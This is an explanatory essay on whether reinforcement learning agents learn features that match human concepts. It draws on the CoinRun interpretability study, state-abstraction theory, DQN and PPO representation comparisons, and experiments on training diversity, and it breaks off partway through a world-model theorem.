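# Do the Features Learned by Reinforcement Learning Agents Match Human Concepts?

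## What a reward-trained agent learns and what counts as a match

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in some environment (a video game, a chessboard, a simulated robot body) and receives a number, the reward, that is higher when things go well. Nobody shows it the right action, so it has to explore, and only the reward indicates whether an action was good. Botvinick, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications*, contrast this with supervised learning, where the training data contain the correct answers. Most agents today are neural networks, large webs of simple units whose connection strengths, or weights, change during training.

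Such a network develops internal patterns of activity that respond to things in its input. In a game with coins, one pattern may become active whenever a coin is on the screen. Or no pattern may do this, and the network may earn its reward by responding to something players have no word for. People divide the game into coins, enemies and walls. Whether the agent divides it the same way is an empirical question, but it is hard to pose because "the same" can mean at least four things.

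### One pass of the training loop

*Understanding RL Vision*, a 2020 article, describes an agent that plays CoinRun, a platform game in which the player dodges enemies and buzzsaws to collect a coin at the end of the level. The game generates every level at random. The agent gets a fixed reward for collecting the coin and no other reward.

At each step the network receives an observation of the game's current state, a single image of 64 by 64 pixels. From this image it computes a policy and a value function. The policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. In CoinRun it assigns a probability to each of nine possible actions, and the program samples the next action from these probabilities. The value function estimates the future reward the agent will collect from the current state. The game then advances one step and returns a new image and a reward, which is nearly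 always zero.

"Future reward" needs a definition, since a coin now is usually better than a coin later. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the return from time t as

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

where r_t is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The value of a state is the expected return from it, given the policy. The CoinRun agent had γ = 0.999, so if a coin worth 1 is certain to arrive in 100 steps, the present state has a value of about 0.90. Since the coin is the only reward, the value function in this game amounts to the probability of finishing the level, marked down for delay.

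Learning comes from the gap between the estimate and what happened next. The simplest rule is temporal-difference learning:

V(s) ← V(s) + η [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s′ is the next state and η is a small step size. Suppose the network assigns a state the value 0.80, the agent jumps and receives no reward, and the network assigns the new state 0.90. The term in brackets is then 0.999 × 0.90 − 0.80, or about 0.10. With η = 0.1, the value of the old state should rise to about 0.81.

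A network computes every value from the image with the same weights, so it can't store the new number in a separate entry for each state, as a table could. Instead, an algorithm called backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus to work out how the error depends on each weight, and the training program moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. An adjustment after one jump over one buzzsaw therefore also changes the outputs for other images. Over millions of steps, this favours patterns of activity that help with many images at once, which is roughly why a network trained only on a score develops reusable features.

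Experiments on this question often use two training methods. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), which learns a value for each action in each state and takes the action with the highest value, apart from a share of random actions for exploration. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), the method used to train the CoinRun agent. PPO adjusts the policy directly, making an action more probable if it turned out better than the value function predicted and less probable if it turned out worse. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change the probability by more than about 20% in one update. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored with random behaviour at 0 and the best result at 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping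 and −0.39 without any such limit.

Details of this kind can affect which differences an agent has reason to learn. Mnih and colleagues set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 during training so that they could use the same settings across seven games. They noted that the agent then cannot distinguish between rewards of different sizes. A human player may care whether a target is worth ten points or two hundred, but the agent receives the same reward for both.

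### Activations, layers and features

A network's units are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The output is called the unit's activation. The 2013 DQN had no built-in representation of a ball or a paddle. It took four consecutive greyscale frames as input, passed them through two layers of small image filters and a layer of 256 units, and produced one number per available action.

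A feature is a pattern of activity inside a network that responds to some property of the input. The pattern can be a single unit but often spans several. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) spent thousands of hours studying individual units, many of them in an image classifier called InceptionV1. They found detectors for edges and curves in early layers and for dog heads in later ones. They also found one unit that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They proposed treating a feature as a direction in a layer's activations, which is a weighted combination of units. Researchers still use the term in different ways. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four usages: single neurons, directions, nodes in a circuit, and the elements that a sparse autoencoder learns. The last is now dominant. A sparse autoencoder is a second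 network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use "feature" for any model representation that corresponds to a human-interpretable concept. That is convenient for a survey, but it makes features match human concepts by definition. The neutral definition above leaves open whether people have a category for whatever the feature responds to. Barez and colleagues also use "concept" more broadly than people do in everyday speech, to mean any distinct, reusable unit of information, even one with no natural human description. They add that researchers have done little to characterise the units people cannot name.

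### Labels carry human categories and a score does not

An image classifier is trained on categories that people chose. People label leopards and cheetahs separately, for example, and training penalises the network for each photograph it mislabels. The network can still learn to tell the categories apart by properties other than the ones people have in mind. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) cites a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background.

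The CoinRun network had much less information to learn from, only images and a number at the end of each successful level. The number does not show which pixels were the coin, or that the buzzsaw that ended the last attempt is the same kind of thing as the one now ahead. *Physics Steering* (2025) similarly argues that language models can pick up human concepts from the structure of text, so there is less reason to expect those concepts in a model that learns from physics data containing no text.

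Still, the gap is narrower than this suggests. Programmers built CoinRun out of coins, saws and enemies, and an agent that cannot tell a saw from a box that is safe to land on will lose levels. The task can therefore supply a category that the reward doesn't specify. One can also partly calculate in advance which distinctions a reward requires.

### What a human concept is

Philosophers disagree about what concepts are. The main candidates in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) are mental representations, abilities and abstract objects. An experimenter doesn't have to choose between them, because there is much more agreement about what concepts do. Freiesleben takes this approach and identifies two roles. A concept classifies things, applying to some and not to others, and it enables whoever has it to do things. For example, a child who has learned addition can answer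 sums she has never seen. She may also have learned it only in part, and be able to add positive numbers but not negative ones.

A human concept is a category that people use to sort things, defined by the cases it covers and the part it plays in thought and action. In CoinRun, the concept "coin" covers every coin, wherever it lies and whatever is behind it. The concept leads players to head for the coin, expect the level to end when they touch it, and look for coins in the next game they try. Shanahan and Mitchell (2022), in *Abstraction for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put most weight on this transfer to new situations, holding that a useful concept has to apply more widely than the situations in which the learner acquired it.

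### Four respects in which a feature can match

A driver who cannot tell red from green still stops at red lights, because she knows the red lamp is the top one. At an ordinary junction, nobody could distinguish her from any other driver. Does what goes on in her head match the concept "red light"?

A feature can match a human concept in some respects and not others. One respect is whether it responds to the cases the concept covers, including cases that did not occur in training. The driver sorts upright signals correctly by position for years, then meets a single lamp at some roadworks, where position is no help. Position was a proxy feature, meaning a property that accompanies the intended category in training but may not do so later.

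A feature can also match a human concept in the sense that an observer could tell from the agent's internal state alone whether the concept applies. Researchers test this in networks with a probe, a simple model trained to predict a human concept from activations. The driver would pass a similar test without seeing red. If her eyes go to the top lamp whenever it is lit, a simple program could predict "red" from camera footage of her gaze with almost no errors.

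A match can also depend on whether the agent uses a feature to choose its actions. Imagine that the red lamp also looks slightly dimmer to the driver, but she has never paid attention to this. A good enough brain scanner might pick up the dimness, and one could then read "red" from it, even though her braking does not depend on it. Finding that out requires an intervention. She brakes as before if we change the lamp's brightness, but drives on if we move the red lamp to the bottom. *Representation in large language models* (2025) reviews criteria from the philosopher Harding, who requires first that activations carry information about a property and then that the system use this information for its task. Freiesleben also requires both. On his account, a part of a model represents a concept only if it becomes active for instances of the concept and if removing or manipulating it changes the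 concept's role in the model's predictions.

The fourth respect is similarity structure, meaning which pairs of items a system treats as alike. When asked to arrange twenty coloured lamps, placing similar ones close together, most people will put the red and green lamps far apart. A driver with red-green colour blindness will mix them up, even though that driver brakes at the same junctions as other people.

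A result in one respect doesn't establish a result in another, so a claim that a feature matches a concept has to name the respect. Which one matters depends on what the match is for. Predicting an agent's behaviour in unfamiliar levels, for example, requires the sorting to agree. Someone who wants an alarm that goes off when the agent has noticed an enemy needs readability, and should also check use.

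Sorting also makes it hard to say what counts as a mistake. In one CoinRun episode, the value estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background happened to lie next to a wall. The researchers called this a hallucinated coin, which is fair if the feature stands for coins. But the feature may stand for curved yellow-brown shapes beside walls, in which case it responded as it always does. Telling which reading is right requires new cases, chosen so that the feature would respond differently under each.

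### Why a match matters

People use human concepts to check and correct an agent. An engineer may want to know whether it notices buzzsaws and, if it doesn't, to fix only that. The CoinRun researchers tried the reverse. They found a feature for buzzsaws and edited the weights by hand to make the agent blind to them. The share of levels it failed by hitting a buzzsaw rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while failures from other causes hardly changed. The edit targeted a human concept and had the expected effect, but it was incomplete. When the researchers made buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, it failed 32.20% of levels by hitting one, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them. Six years later, Barez and colleagues still consider it an open problem to get from explaining a mechanism to reliably controlling behaviour, and they warn that an intervention that works in one setting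 may fail in another.

If no feature corresponds to what people care about, such an edit has no target. Finding the parts of a system's internal description that correspond to those things is called ontology identification.

### Whose concepts?

Human categories vary with culture, age and expertise. The distinction between cutting and breaking seems obvious to English speakers but is not universal across cultures, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. There is evidence, however, that cultures share the dimensions by which they organise ways of moving about. Children seem to lack a concept of belief that they can put into words until they are three or four. Experienced chess players recognise a category that beginners don't, the passed pawn, which no enemy pawn can block or capture on its way to the far end of the board.

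A single person doesn't sort things consistently either, relying sometimes on resemblance to a typical case, sometimes on remembered examples and sometimes on a theory of what makes something the kind of thing it is. Children reliably answer that an animal born a skunk is still a skunk after it has come to look and behave like a cat. If the experimenters had shown them only a photograph of the animal at the end, they would presumably have answered "cat". A network that sorted such photographs the same way would match the children's answers to the photographs but contradict the answer they give when they know the animal was born a skunk.

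Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it. This is a reasonable definition but a poor standard for a test, because any feature will pass if a researcher studies it for long enough and names it. For example, Olah and colleagues found units in their classifier that respond to fine detail on one side and blur on the other, a useful cue for the edge of an object. They had not anticipated such a feature, but once they named it the high-low frequency detector, it matched a human concept by Freiesleben's criterion.

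A test therefore needs a stated human reference, and the experimenter should fix it before looking inside the network. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) defines its problem as learning representations that let a machine communicate with "a specific human stakeholder". For CoinRun, the reference might be adults who have played for ten minutes and then sort cropped screenshots by what a player should do about the object shown. The game's programmers, sorting by each object's name in the source code, would be a different reference, and an agent could match one but not the other.

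## Working out which distinctions the reward requires

Before looking inside a network, one can work out from the task which situations an agent must tell apart to do well. This requires an exact description of the task, and the standard one is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, the expected reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ.

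A state abstraction groups together states that do not differ in ways that matter for the task. Konidaris (2019), in *On the necessity of abstraction*, gives the example of three chessboards that look very different but have their pieces in the same position. A robot's camera would produce three quite different images, but the robot can treat them as the same state when choosing a move.

"Do not differ for the task" can mean several things. Walsh, Li and Littman set out five definitions of when states can be grouped in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (2006), and summarise them in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. The finest grouping preserves the full model of the task, so two states share a group only if every action earns the same reward in both and has the same chance of leading to each group. A coarser grouping preserves the optimal action values.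 The value Q*(s, a) is the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on, and two states share a group only if these values agree for every action. The coarsest grouping preserves only the optimal action, so it can join any states in which the same action is best. The other two definitions lie between the finest and the coarsest. One preserves the action values under every policy, and the other preserves the best action together with its value.

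### Apples and tomatoes

Take an invented task with four kinds of item. The agent sees one item, eats it or skips it, and the episode ends.

| Item | Reward for eating | Reward for skipping | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ripe apple | 1 | 0 | Eat |
| Ripe tomato | 2 | 0 | Eat |
| Unripe apple | −1 | 0 | Skip |
| Unripe tomato | −1 | 0 | Skip |

Since nothing happens after the one action, the rewards are also the optimal action values. Grouping the items by these values gives three classes: ripe apples, ripe tomatoes, and everything unripe. Grouping them by optimal action gives two, things to eat and things to skip. Neither grouping matches a greengrocer's division into apples and tomatoes. An agent with three classes can tell an apple from a tomato only when both are ripe, and one with two classes can't tell them apart at all.

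The two classes do match a different human concept, ripeness. This reward therefore requires one human distinction and not another, which is a further reason to choose in advance which human concepts to use for comparison.

Small changes to the task can change how the optimal action values group the items. If the designer set every positive reward to 1, as Mnih and colleagues did for their Atari agents, a ripe tomato would be worth the same as a ripe apple, and the three classes would become two. Suppose instead that the original rewards stay in place, but a skipped unripe item comes back ripe on the next turn. With γ = 0.9, skipping an unripe apple is then worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and skipping an unripe tomato is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The optimal action values now separate all four items, although the best actions haven't changed. Merging these four classes in pairs can recover the greengrocer's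 division, which can't be recovered from the original three because they put both unripe items in the same class.

The coarsest grouping is enough for good behaviour if the agent already has the right policy. If the agent is still learning, it depends on the method. For example, an agent might reach a fork with a ripe apple worth 1 to the left and a ripe tomato worth 2 to the right. An agent that learns values but treats both fruits as one state has a single value for eating them, somewhere between 1 and 2. Both turns lead to that value, so the agent has no reason to prefer the right. An agent that adjusts its policy directly from the total reward can learn to turn right even if it treats the fruits as the same, because it collects more reward after turning right.

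The general results agree with this. Q-learning, the value-learning method that DQN builds on, reaches an optimal policy if the grouping preserves the full model or the optimal action values. If it preserves only the optimal action, Q-learning can settle on a worse policy, though Walsh and colleagues note that methods that search for a policy directly may still work. They also give a gridworld (a task in which the agent moves between the cells of a grid) whose states consist of a horizontal position, a vertical position, a colour and a counter. Preserving the optimal action values requires both positions and the colour. The horizontal position is enough to preserve the optimal action, but planning with it alone produces a suboptimal policy.

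Value learning therefore encourages an agent to make distinctions that a policy-learning agent doesn't need, even when both agents end up behaving the same way.

### Bisimulation and homomorphism

The finest grouping has a name of its own, bisimulation. Two states s and t are bisimilar if, for every action a and every group C of bisimilar states,

R(s, a) = R(t, a) and Σ_{s′∈C} P(s, a, s′) = Σ_{s′∈C} P(t, a, s′)

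The sums are the chances of landing anywhere in C. Although this definition refers to the groups it defines, Dean and Givan's *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (1997) gives an algorithm for finding them. It refines a starting partition until, for each action, all the states in a block have the same probability of moving to each other block. In the version of the fruit task where skipped items ripen, the starting partition groups the items by their immediate rewards. Unripe apples and unripe tomatoes start in the same block, since eating either one gives a reward of −1 and skipping either one gives 0. But skipping the apple leads to the ripe-apple group and skipping the tomato leads to the ripe-tomato group, so the algorithm splits the block, after which no further splits are needed.

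Bisimulation compares states action by action, east with east and north with north, so it misses symmetries that people find obvious. Ravindran and Barto (2001), in *Symmetries and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, describe a gridworld in which the whole top row is the goal. Every cell in a row is equally far from the goal, so bisimulation reduces the grid to a single column. If the goal is instead the north-east corner, cell A and its mirror image B across the diagonal are equally far from it, but the way there is east from A and north from B. Bisimulation can't reduce this grid at all.

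Their remedy is the MDP homomorphism, a mapping from the original task to a smaller one that may relabel the actions differently in each state. It consists of a function f that maps states to states of the smaller task and, for each state s, a function g_s that maps the actions available there. Writing P′ and R′ for the transition probabilities and rewards of the smaller task, the conditions are

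P′(f(s), g_s(a), f(s′)) = Σ_{s″∈[s′]} P(s, a, s″)

R′(f(s), g_s(a)) = R(s, a)

where [s′] is the set of all states that f maps to the same place as s′. In the corner-goal grid, f sends A and B to one state, and the relabelling turns "east from A" and "north from B" into one action, a step towards the goal. Ravindran and Barto proved that state-action pairs with the same image have the same optimal value. They also proved that an optimal policy for the small task, translated back, is optimal for the large one.

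A homomorphism can group states differently than their best actions would. The symmetry groups A and B together, even though their best actions differ. A cell next to the goal and a cell ten steps away may both have "east" as their best action but little else in common.

Exact equivalence is rare outside toy problems. As Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, point out, a rule that joins only identical situations finds nothing to join in an environment where no two are exactly alike. One can loosen the rule and limit the damage. Ravindran and Barto, in *Approximate Homomorphisms*, average over states that behave slightly differently and prove that the resulting policy loses at most

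2/(1 − γ) × [K_r + γ/(1 − γ) × δ × K_p/2]

in any state. K_r is the largest error in the rewards, K_p the largest total error in the transition probabilities, and δ the range of rewards in the small task.

The guarantee can be weak. Suppose that going east from A works 90% of the time and going north from B works 80% of the time, and that the agent otherwise stays put. If we treat both as 85%, K_p is 0.1. With no error in the rewards, a single reward of 1 at the goal and γ = 0.9, the formula allows a loss of up to 9, even though no state is worth more than 1. In practice the merger would probably cause no loss, since a step towards the goal is still the best move from either cell. So an agent can often use coarser groups than the theory guarantees to be safe, and the exact calculation can overstate which distinctions it needs.

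### What a network may carry beyond the minimum

These calculations give the minimum that an agent must distinguish, but it may distinguish more. Pictures of an unripe apple and an unripe tomato differ in many pixels, so they will usually produce different activations even before training. The reward in the fruit task favors neither preserving nor erasing that difference.

Layered networks seem to discard some of the information in their input. Konidaris argues that deep networks perform state abstraction implicitly, because the policy depends only on the final layer and the earlier layers have to turn the image into something useful for it. In lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin, Hanna treats the first few layers of a network as the abstraction function φ. But activations are continuous, and two images hardly ever produce exactly the same ones, so in practice researchers measure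 how similar the activations for two states are, or how much information they carry about some property.

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, compared such measurements with a theoretical minimum. They studied PPO and two related methods, in which an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" estimates values. The two often share most of a network. The paper illustrates what each needs with an assembly line on which an agent accepts or rejects parts. The most compressed representation that lets the actor behave optimally has two states, "accept" and "reject", like the two classes of fruit. The critic needs a separate state for every possible value, and the value depends on how many parts are left to inspect. An agent given only the critic's compressed states could not tell which part to accept.

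The researchers then trained agents on Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes CoinRun, once with the actor and critic sharing a network and once with separate networks. With PPO, the separate networks specialised roughly as the theory predicts. Compared with the shared features, the actor's features carried 23% more information about which action the agent had just taken and 20% less about which training level it was in. The critic's features carried 48% less information about the action and 35% more about the level.

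However, the actor's features also carried 37% more information about value than the shared ones, although choosing the right action doesn't require it. Garcin and colleagues attribute this to the training data. The critic influences which actions the agent tries, and this leads the agent to see images that contain more information about value. The share of that information that the actor extracted did not change significantly. A network can therefore represent some information because of what it sees during training, even if the reward doesn't require it.

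### The same maze, two groupings

*Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) provides the clearest test of whether the training method affects the grouping. It uses a gridworld version of a labyrinth that neuroscientists had built for mice, in which an animal reaches the goal after six choices between two branches. The agent sees the maze from above and can move in four directions. It gets a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere, and an episode ends after 200 steps if it hasn't reached the goal.

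A branching maze has many symmetries. Two mirror-image dead ends off the same wrong corridor, for example, are equivalent once you swap left and right. The researchers worked out an exact homomorphism, which gave them a list of symmetric pairs of states. They made a second list of pairs that share the same best action. They trained one network with DQN and another with PPO. The networks had two layers of image filters followed by two layers of 128 units, and differed only in their outputs. Both learned to solve the maze consistently.

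The researchers recorded each layer's activations for every state, subtracted the average, and computed the cosine similarity between states, which is 1 when two activation patterns point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. This is a form of representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. In the DQN network, symmetric states had similar activations, but states with the same best action did not. The PPO network showed the reverse. PPO's policy and value outputs shared the same layers, but it estimated values less accurately than DQN, so the training signal for the policy seems to have dominated. In both networks, these patterns of similarity appeared before performance peaked.

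Of all pairs of states, 2.4% are symmetric and 30% share a best action. Because 62% of the symmetric pairs also share a best action, a network that groups states by symmetry will show some similarity between same-action states too. But only 5% of the same-action pairs are symmetric, so PPO's grouping by action can't be a side effect of symmetry.

The figures also show that states can have highly similar representations without being merged. The best actions differ in the other 38% of symmetric pairs, and DQN solved the maze, so its last layer must still have distinguished many of those states. The maze result also can't establish that DQN learned the symmetry itself. Symmetric states have equal optimal values, and Halvagal and colleagues acknowledge that in this environment a good encoding of value produces the same structure as the homomorphism. The more modest claim that DQN groups states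 of equal value would explain the result equally well.

DQN and PPO differ in their data as well as their objective. DQN learns from a store of old experience, while PPO learns only from what its current policy has just done. To test which difference explains how they group states, the researchers trained a third agent with Deep SARSA, which learns values like DQN but from current experience like PPO. On a smaller maze with four levels of branching, it grouped states by symmetry, as DQN did, and only weakly by action. This suggests that the objective, rather than the source of the data, explains the difference. However, to help SARSA learn, the researchers added a reward based on the distance to the goal. Symmetric states are equally far from the goal, so the extra reward may itself have encouraged the grouping.

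The contrast between DQN's grouping by symmetry and PPO's grouping by action was weaker outside the maze. In Cartpole the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and Pong is a simple table-tennis video game. Neither has a known, computable exact homomorphism, so the researchers compared states with their mirror images, left to right in Cartpole and top to bottom in Pong. In Cartpole, each network had similar activations for states in which it chose the same action, but only DQN also showed raised similarity for mirrored states. In Pong, DQN's similarity for mirrored states was only slightly above the baseline. PPO's grouping by action appeared only in the later layers and was strongest at the output that selects the action.

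### Whether the grouping affects later learning

Halvagal and colleagues expected the way agents group states to matter when they move to a new game, even if they score equally well on the first. Their reason was that a mirror symmetry can carry over to another game, while the link between a picture and a particular button usually can't. They trained agents on one of three Atari games (Breakout, Space Invaders or Pong) for 10 million steps, replaced the output layer, and trained them on another.

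DQN scored higher than an agent without the earlier training in five of the six combinations, though one of those gains was only 0.01. The largest gain was in Breakout after Space Invaders, from 4.15 to 5.45. PPO scored lower than an agent without the earlier training in five of the six. QRDQN, a variant of DQN, had more mixed results. In a separate comparison, DQN's performance fell less than PPO's when the researchers rotated the images.

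The evidence is suggestive but thin. There were three runs per condition, and several gains are smaller than the spread between runs. DQN's one clear failure was in Pong after Space Invaders, where its score fell from 11.78 to 5.89. The researchers point out that the symmetry changes direction between those two games. It also changes direction between Breakout and Pong, but DQN's score rose to 12.69 there. When the earlier training lasted 200 million steps instead of 10 million, transfer was neutral or negative. The researchers describe the link between grouping and transfer as a correlation. To test whether it is causal, one could train PPO with an added objective that makes it represent the symmetry and check whether transfer improves.

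They also tested Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a 2024 language model that had never trained on the maze. They described a small version of the maze to it in words and symbols and asked for directions to the goal. States with the same best action had similar activations in all six prompt formats. Symmetric states were clearly grouped together only when the prompt drew the maze as a tree in text characters. The grouping was weaker when the prompt listed the connections in order, and it largely disappeared when the same connections were in random order. The model's weights were the same each time, so the way a language model groups states can depend on how the prompt describes the task.

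The study has other limits. The analysis assumes that each image corresponds to exactly one state, so it doesn't cover agents that need memory because they see only part of their surroundings. The researchers used only cosine similarity, and other measures might reveal different structure. They left several families of algorithms untested, including those that learn an explicit model of the environment, and they have no theory that predicts which symmetries a given algorithm will learn. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) gives some independent support for the broader point that the algorithm matters. It compared four algorithms on Atari games, including DQN and PPO, and found that they differed in which objects most influenced the network's output.

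Two agents can therefore perform equally well and still learn different distinctions. Suppose a DQN agent and a PPO agent have both mastered the original fruit task, so each eats everything ripe and skips everything unripe. The DQN agent has to give ripe tomatoes a higher value than ripe apples. The PPO agent's policy doesn't need to distinguish them, although its value estimate does, and in the maze the value estimate had little influence on the shared features. Someone who wanted to use the agents' activations to pick out ripe tomatoes would have good reason to expect success with DQN, but would have to test whether it works with PPO.

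## Judging whether training is varied enough to teach human categories

A reward determines the minimum an agent must distinguish, but what the agent learns also depends on the situations it encounters. Suppose the fruit task always showed ripe fruit under a bright lamp and unripe fruit in the shade. An agent could then collect every reward by responding to brightness. If the lighting changed at random, only ripeness would still predict the reward. This suggests that varied enough training might push agents towards human categories, because the alternatives would no longer predict the reward.

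### Varying the levels in CoinRun

The CoinRun researchers proposed a version of this idea in 2020, which they called the diversity hypothesis. They suggested that a network usually develops features people can interpret if and only if its training is varied enough at the same level of abstraction as those features. They argued for the "only if" because people can interpret only fairly general features, and an agent that sees little variety can memorise instead of generalising. They were less sure of the "if". Variety can't produce a feature that is irrelevant to the task, but they expected it to be enough in most cases, because agents usually fail to generalise for lack of variety.

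The idea came from looking inside the researchers' network, which they had trained with PPO for about 2 billion steps. Of its five convolutional layers (layers of small image filters), only the third had features that were easy to interpret, and these located objects such as coins, saws and enemies. CoinRun randomises the arrangement of these objects. It draws their pictures from a small fixed set, and the early layers seemed to consist mostly of memorised colour patterns. The rules of the game never change, and the later layers combined objects in ways the researchers couldn't decipher.

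To find the features, they first worked out how much each activation contributed to the value estimate. Write A(x) for the third layer's activations on image x, and F for the rest of the network, so that the value is V(x) = F(A(x)). The contributions are

A(x) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. In effect, the calculation turns the activations up from zero to their actual strength and records how much each one changes the estimate along the way. The contributions add up to V(x) − F(0). The researchers then collected them for a few thousand images and applied non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of numbers as combinations of a few recurring patterns. Each pattern was a candidate feature.

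To test the hypothesis, they trained two networks on each of seven numbers of levels. Two researchers rated eight features from each network without being told how many levels it had trained on. They judged whether a feature consistently picked out the same objects and whether its effect on the value estimate made sense. The averages were:

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features rated interpretable |
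|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

Every network completed more than 99% of the levels it had trained on, so this difference doesn't show up in the training score. In a network trained on 100 levels, the value estimate rose smoothly from start to finish, as if the network had memorised how much time was left. Its features focused on irrelevant background objects.

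Between 100 and 1,000 training levels, the agents got better at unseen levels, but their features became no easier to interpret. The ratings are also noisy. For one of the 100-level networks, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The raters weren't fully blind, because they could tell from a smooth value graph that a network had seen few levels. They also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Still, both raters scored both networks much higher at 100,000 levels than at 100, so the overall rise in interpretability is probably real. The researchers called the results illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

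Their weight edits don't depend on anyone's opinion of a feature. To blind the agent to a feature with direction v, they multiplied the next layer's weights by

P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

which removes the part of the activations that lies along v and leaves the rest alone. The buzzsaw edit described earlier raised failures about 39% of the way to the rate with invisible saws, which would be complete blindness. Repeating the edit got them to about 50% before the agent's other abilities suffered. A second edit targeted enemies moving left. Failures from these rose from 0.16% to 4.69%, and failures from enemies moving right rose from 0.12% to 0.97%, perhaps because enemies can turn round. The agent therefore used both features, though neither edit amounted to complete blindness. But the researchers made these edits to the agent with unlimited levels, so they can't tell us whether an agent trained on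 100 levels would have been harder to edit.

The agent's mistakes suggest what the training failed to vary. Besides treating a background shape as a coin, the network once responded to the agent's own crouching figure with its buzzsaw feature, and the value estimate fell from 94% to 85% for a single step. The researchers suspected that the network recognised objects by small configurations of pixels, which is enough when a game contains so few pictures. They tried retraining it with randomly generated pictures of the objects, and separately with noise added to the images. Neither change improved the results of a standard technique that starts from random noise and adjusts the image to activate a chosen feature, which had produced only clouds of colour for the CoinRun network. The researchers suggested that variety may have to be judged by what the task requires, since an agent could still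 complete the redrawn game using visual shortcuts.

In CoinRun, a coin and a long wall both appear at the end of every level. If the value estimate should rise by 2% when the end comes into view, the network can add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall, with the same result. Another million levels of the same kind wouldn't separate the two, and agents trained with the coin always at the far end have run past it once researchers moved it. The number of levels is therefore a poor measure of variety by itself. To judge whether training is varied enough to teach a given human category, one would list the properties that accompany it and check that each sometimes occurs without it.

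### Levels, rules and tasks in later work

Nobody seems to have repeated the CoinRun experiment on a larger scale, with better-blinded raters and other games. Later work mostly measures performance, which can at least indicate how much variety an agent needs before it stops memorising. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023) puts the figure at about 1,000 levels for MiniGrid, a set of simple grid puzzles, and over 10,000 for Procgen, close to where the CoinRun results level off.

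Training doesn't always need more varied levels. *Witness* (2026) trained a model on puzzle games with fixed boards and found that its gains carried over to boards it had never seen, as long as the rules were the same. The experimenters therefore kept the boards fixed and varied the rules. The result may differ from CoinRun's because this model could already complete some levels before any reinforcement learning.

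A controlled test of how training variety affects internal features has to come from outside reinforcement learning. In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 tasks about whole numbers, such as addition or summing the digits. They then fitted linear probes to predict properties that the networks had not been trained to output. A probe's score, R², is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 if it does no better than guessing the average. For transformers, the type of network behind most language models, the score rose from 0.200 after one task to 0.371 after sixteen. A simpler type of network showed no such trend.

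When the experiment was repeated with permutations (orderings of a list), the score rose from 0.207 after one task to 0.308 after eight, then fell slightly to 0.301. An untrained network scored 0.215, so learning a single task did not make the other properties easier to read.

The choice of training tasks strongly affected how well transformers learned a new one. Transformers trained on eight number tasks learned to name the preceding number from twenty examples with 72% accuracy, while those trained on four tasks reached 0.3%. Only the larger set included naming the *next* number, and when Meng and colleagues removed that task, accuracy fell to 17%. Transformers trained on sixteen tasks reached only 21%, partly because the same amount of training had to cover twice as many tasks. A designer who wants an agent to learn a particular human category would probably do better to add one closely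 related task than ten unrelated ones.

### Varying the goals

An agent in the original fruit task never needs to tell an unripe apple from an unripe tomato. If the experimenter sometimes asks it to fetch an apple and sometimes a tomato, ripe or unripe, it has to distinguish all four items. An agent with many goals has to preserve every distinction that matters for any of them, so a wide enough range of goals might force it to learn a lot about its world.

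Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a theorem to this effect. Their environment is an MDP without a fixed reward. It has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and the transition probabilities don't change over time. The agent sees the full state, receives a goal and chooses its actions without randomness. A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent counts as competent if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then anyone who can set it goals and watch what it does can estimate every transition probability P with an error of at most

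√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

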